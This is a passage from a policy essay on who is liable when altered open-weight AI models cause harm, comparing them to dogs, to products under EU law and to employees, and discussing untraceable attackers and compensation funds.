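A person bitten by a Pomeranian or a pit bull can sue the owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Weinstock expects true wolves to appear when agents direct other agents through so many layers that nobody can trace the harm to a person. He also warns about agents that keep running after their owners have forgotten them, comparing them to stray dogs. Under the Animals Act, a keeper who abandons an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it on. A similar rule could keep the person who started an agent responsible for it until they shut it down.

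The framework classifies a particular agent in particular hands, so the same weights can be any of the four animals. An uncensored variant that a known security firm runs on its own network is a pit bull. If a criminal runs the same file under a false name, the victim faces what looks like a wolf, although the criminal is giving it orders. An agent that no living person directs is equally bad for the victim but needs a different response. Investigators can look for a hidden owner in the first case, but finding a person won't help in the second.

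Suppose that a developer publishes a model, a modifier removes its refusals, a host distributes the altered copy, and a user runs it as an agent to extort money from a hospital. Weinstock's two questions, about danger and control, suggest how to divide the responsibility:

- The user chose the victim and could have stopped at any time. They are the keeper and the main wrongdoer, and no new law is needed to say so.
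- The modifier made the model more dangerous and gave it to strangers. Their responsibility should depend on what they knew and how they advertised it. Someone who offers a model for attacks is in a much worse position than someone who offers one for fiction.
- The host had no control over the attack but could have stopped distributing the file. Its responsibility should begin when it learns, or has good reason to suspect, what the file is for.
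- The developer resembles a breeder who sold a strong puppy. It no longer controls the copy, but it chose to release the weights and was best placed to test what people could turn them into.

This division applies Weinstock's ideas and ordinary dog law, but courts haven't adopted it. The developer's share would be the most disputed. Few developers would publish weights if they had to pay for everything that strangers did with altered copies, and the public would lose the benefits of open release. But developers who never had to pay would have less reason to test a model before releasing it.

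Weinstock also suggests that websites could require an agent to carry something that identifies its owner, like a dog's collar. A bank could turn away agents without one, and a shop might let them browse but not buy. This would help with agents that access a site in the normal way, but it would do little about one that hacks in.

Another possible model comes from medieval England. The Charter of the Forest of 1217 required dogs kept in certain royal forests to have three claws cut from a forefoot so that they couldn't chase the deer. The rule resembles a safeguard that a developer builds into a model's weights, but unlike that safeguard, cutting the claws can't be reversed.

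### Products and agents

A trainable AI can also be compared to a product instead of a dog. European law increasingly treats software as a product, and the revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes AI. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, through laws that each member state has to pass. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

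Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is treated as its manufacturer, and could be liable for it. Unlike the one-third rule, this test can depend on whether the change increased the risk, so a modification that takes little compute could qualify. But where product-safety rules set no threshold, the definition of substantial modification covers changes of performance or purpose that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. OpenAI foresaw and tested malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, so a modifier might argue that removing the model's refusals was not a substantial modification.

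The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exempt a hobbyist who uploads an uncensored variant. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so the hospital in the example couldn't use it to recover a ransom. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude image could claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for humiliation alone.

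A developer would probably argue that the model was safe when released and that the modifier created the defect. The victim could reply that everyone knew people would remove the refusals within days, so a model that depended on them for safety was defective from the start. The victim's argument is stronger for a model with seriously dangerous capabilities than for a weak one. Courts haven't yet settled which argument should win.

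The third comparison is with a human agent, such as an employee. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. This comparison fits a business that uses AI to deal with the public. In Weinstock's airline case, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

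The comparison with employees fails for uncensored variants. An employee can refuse an illegal order and can go to prison for obeying it, so the law can deter both the employee and the person giving the order. Fines and prison can't deter a model. The comparison also assumes an employer who benefits from the work, and neither the host nor the original developer has that relationship with a criminal user.

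| | As a dog | As a product | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Breeder, and keeper of the copies it runs | Manufacturer of the original | Employer of its own agents |
| Modifier | Trainer, and keeper of the altered copy | Manufacturer, if the change is substantial and the supply commercial | No clear role |
| Host | Dealer who passes the dog on | Usually outside the directive, unless it appears to be the seller | No clear role |
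| User | Keeper | Liable for their own fault | Employer |

The comparison with dogs is the best starting point for altered models because it gives every party a role and emphasizes control. Product law is better for victims who can't prove what went wrong inside a system. Neither approach covers every case, and the EU has no general law on careless use of AI to cover the rest, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in 2025.

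### When nobody can be found

All of this assumes that the victim can identify who is responsible, which may be impossible with an altered open-weight model. Casper and colleagues describe how such models often pass between many people in several countries, each of whom changes them a little, so it is hard to tell who introduced a harmful behaviour.

Technical methods can help identify the model an attacker used, but even a perfect method wouldn't show who the attacker was. Researchers can compare two models' weights to test whether one descends from the other. Tracing the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods don't handle merged models. Researchers can also put a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into a model before release, but current watermarks can disappear when someone fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model.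 IWF says that image models sometimes contain the names of their training files, but that offenders can delete these names.

Anonymity weakens the deterrent effect of liability as well as the victim's chance of payment. Let *p* be the chance that a modifier's model causes a serious harm, *H* the cost of that harm, *q* the chance that anyone identifies the modifier, and *A* the money the modifier has. Then

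expected payment = *p* × *q* × the smaller of *H* and *A*

Suppose that *p* is 2% and *H* is $1 million, and that a $5,000 safety check would halve the risk. The check would prevent an expected $10,000 of harm, so it is worth doing. But if the modifier has only $50,000 and a 10% chance of being identified, their expected payment is $100. The check would save them $50, so they have no financial reason to spend $5,000 on it. Raising the damages to $10 million would not change their incentive, because they couldn't pay more than the $50,000 they have.

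Legislators can shift some liability to a party that victims can find, such as the host, though a host that fears large claims may remove harmless models too. They can also require anyone who runs a dangerous agent to buy insurance, but a criminal won't buy it. Weinstock mentions a more radical idea, that an AI system might one day need a legal status like a company's so that people could sue it. This status would help a victim only if the system had to hold money or insurance. Otherwise, it could protect the people responsible for the system.

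A compensation fund would probably be more useful to a victim whose attacker nobody can trace. British motor insurers already pay for one that covers people hurt by drivers the police can't identify. The EU's product directive lets member states use or create similar schemes for victims who can't find anyone liable. Governments could finance an AI fund by charging developers, hosts and companies that rent out processors, with higher charges for those whose systems appear most often in claims. The fund would still need a way to establish that an AI system caused the harm, which is harder than recognising that a car has hit someone.
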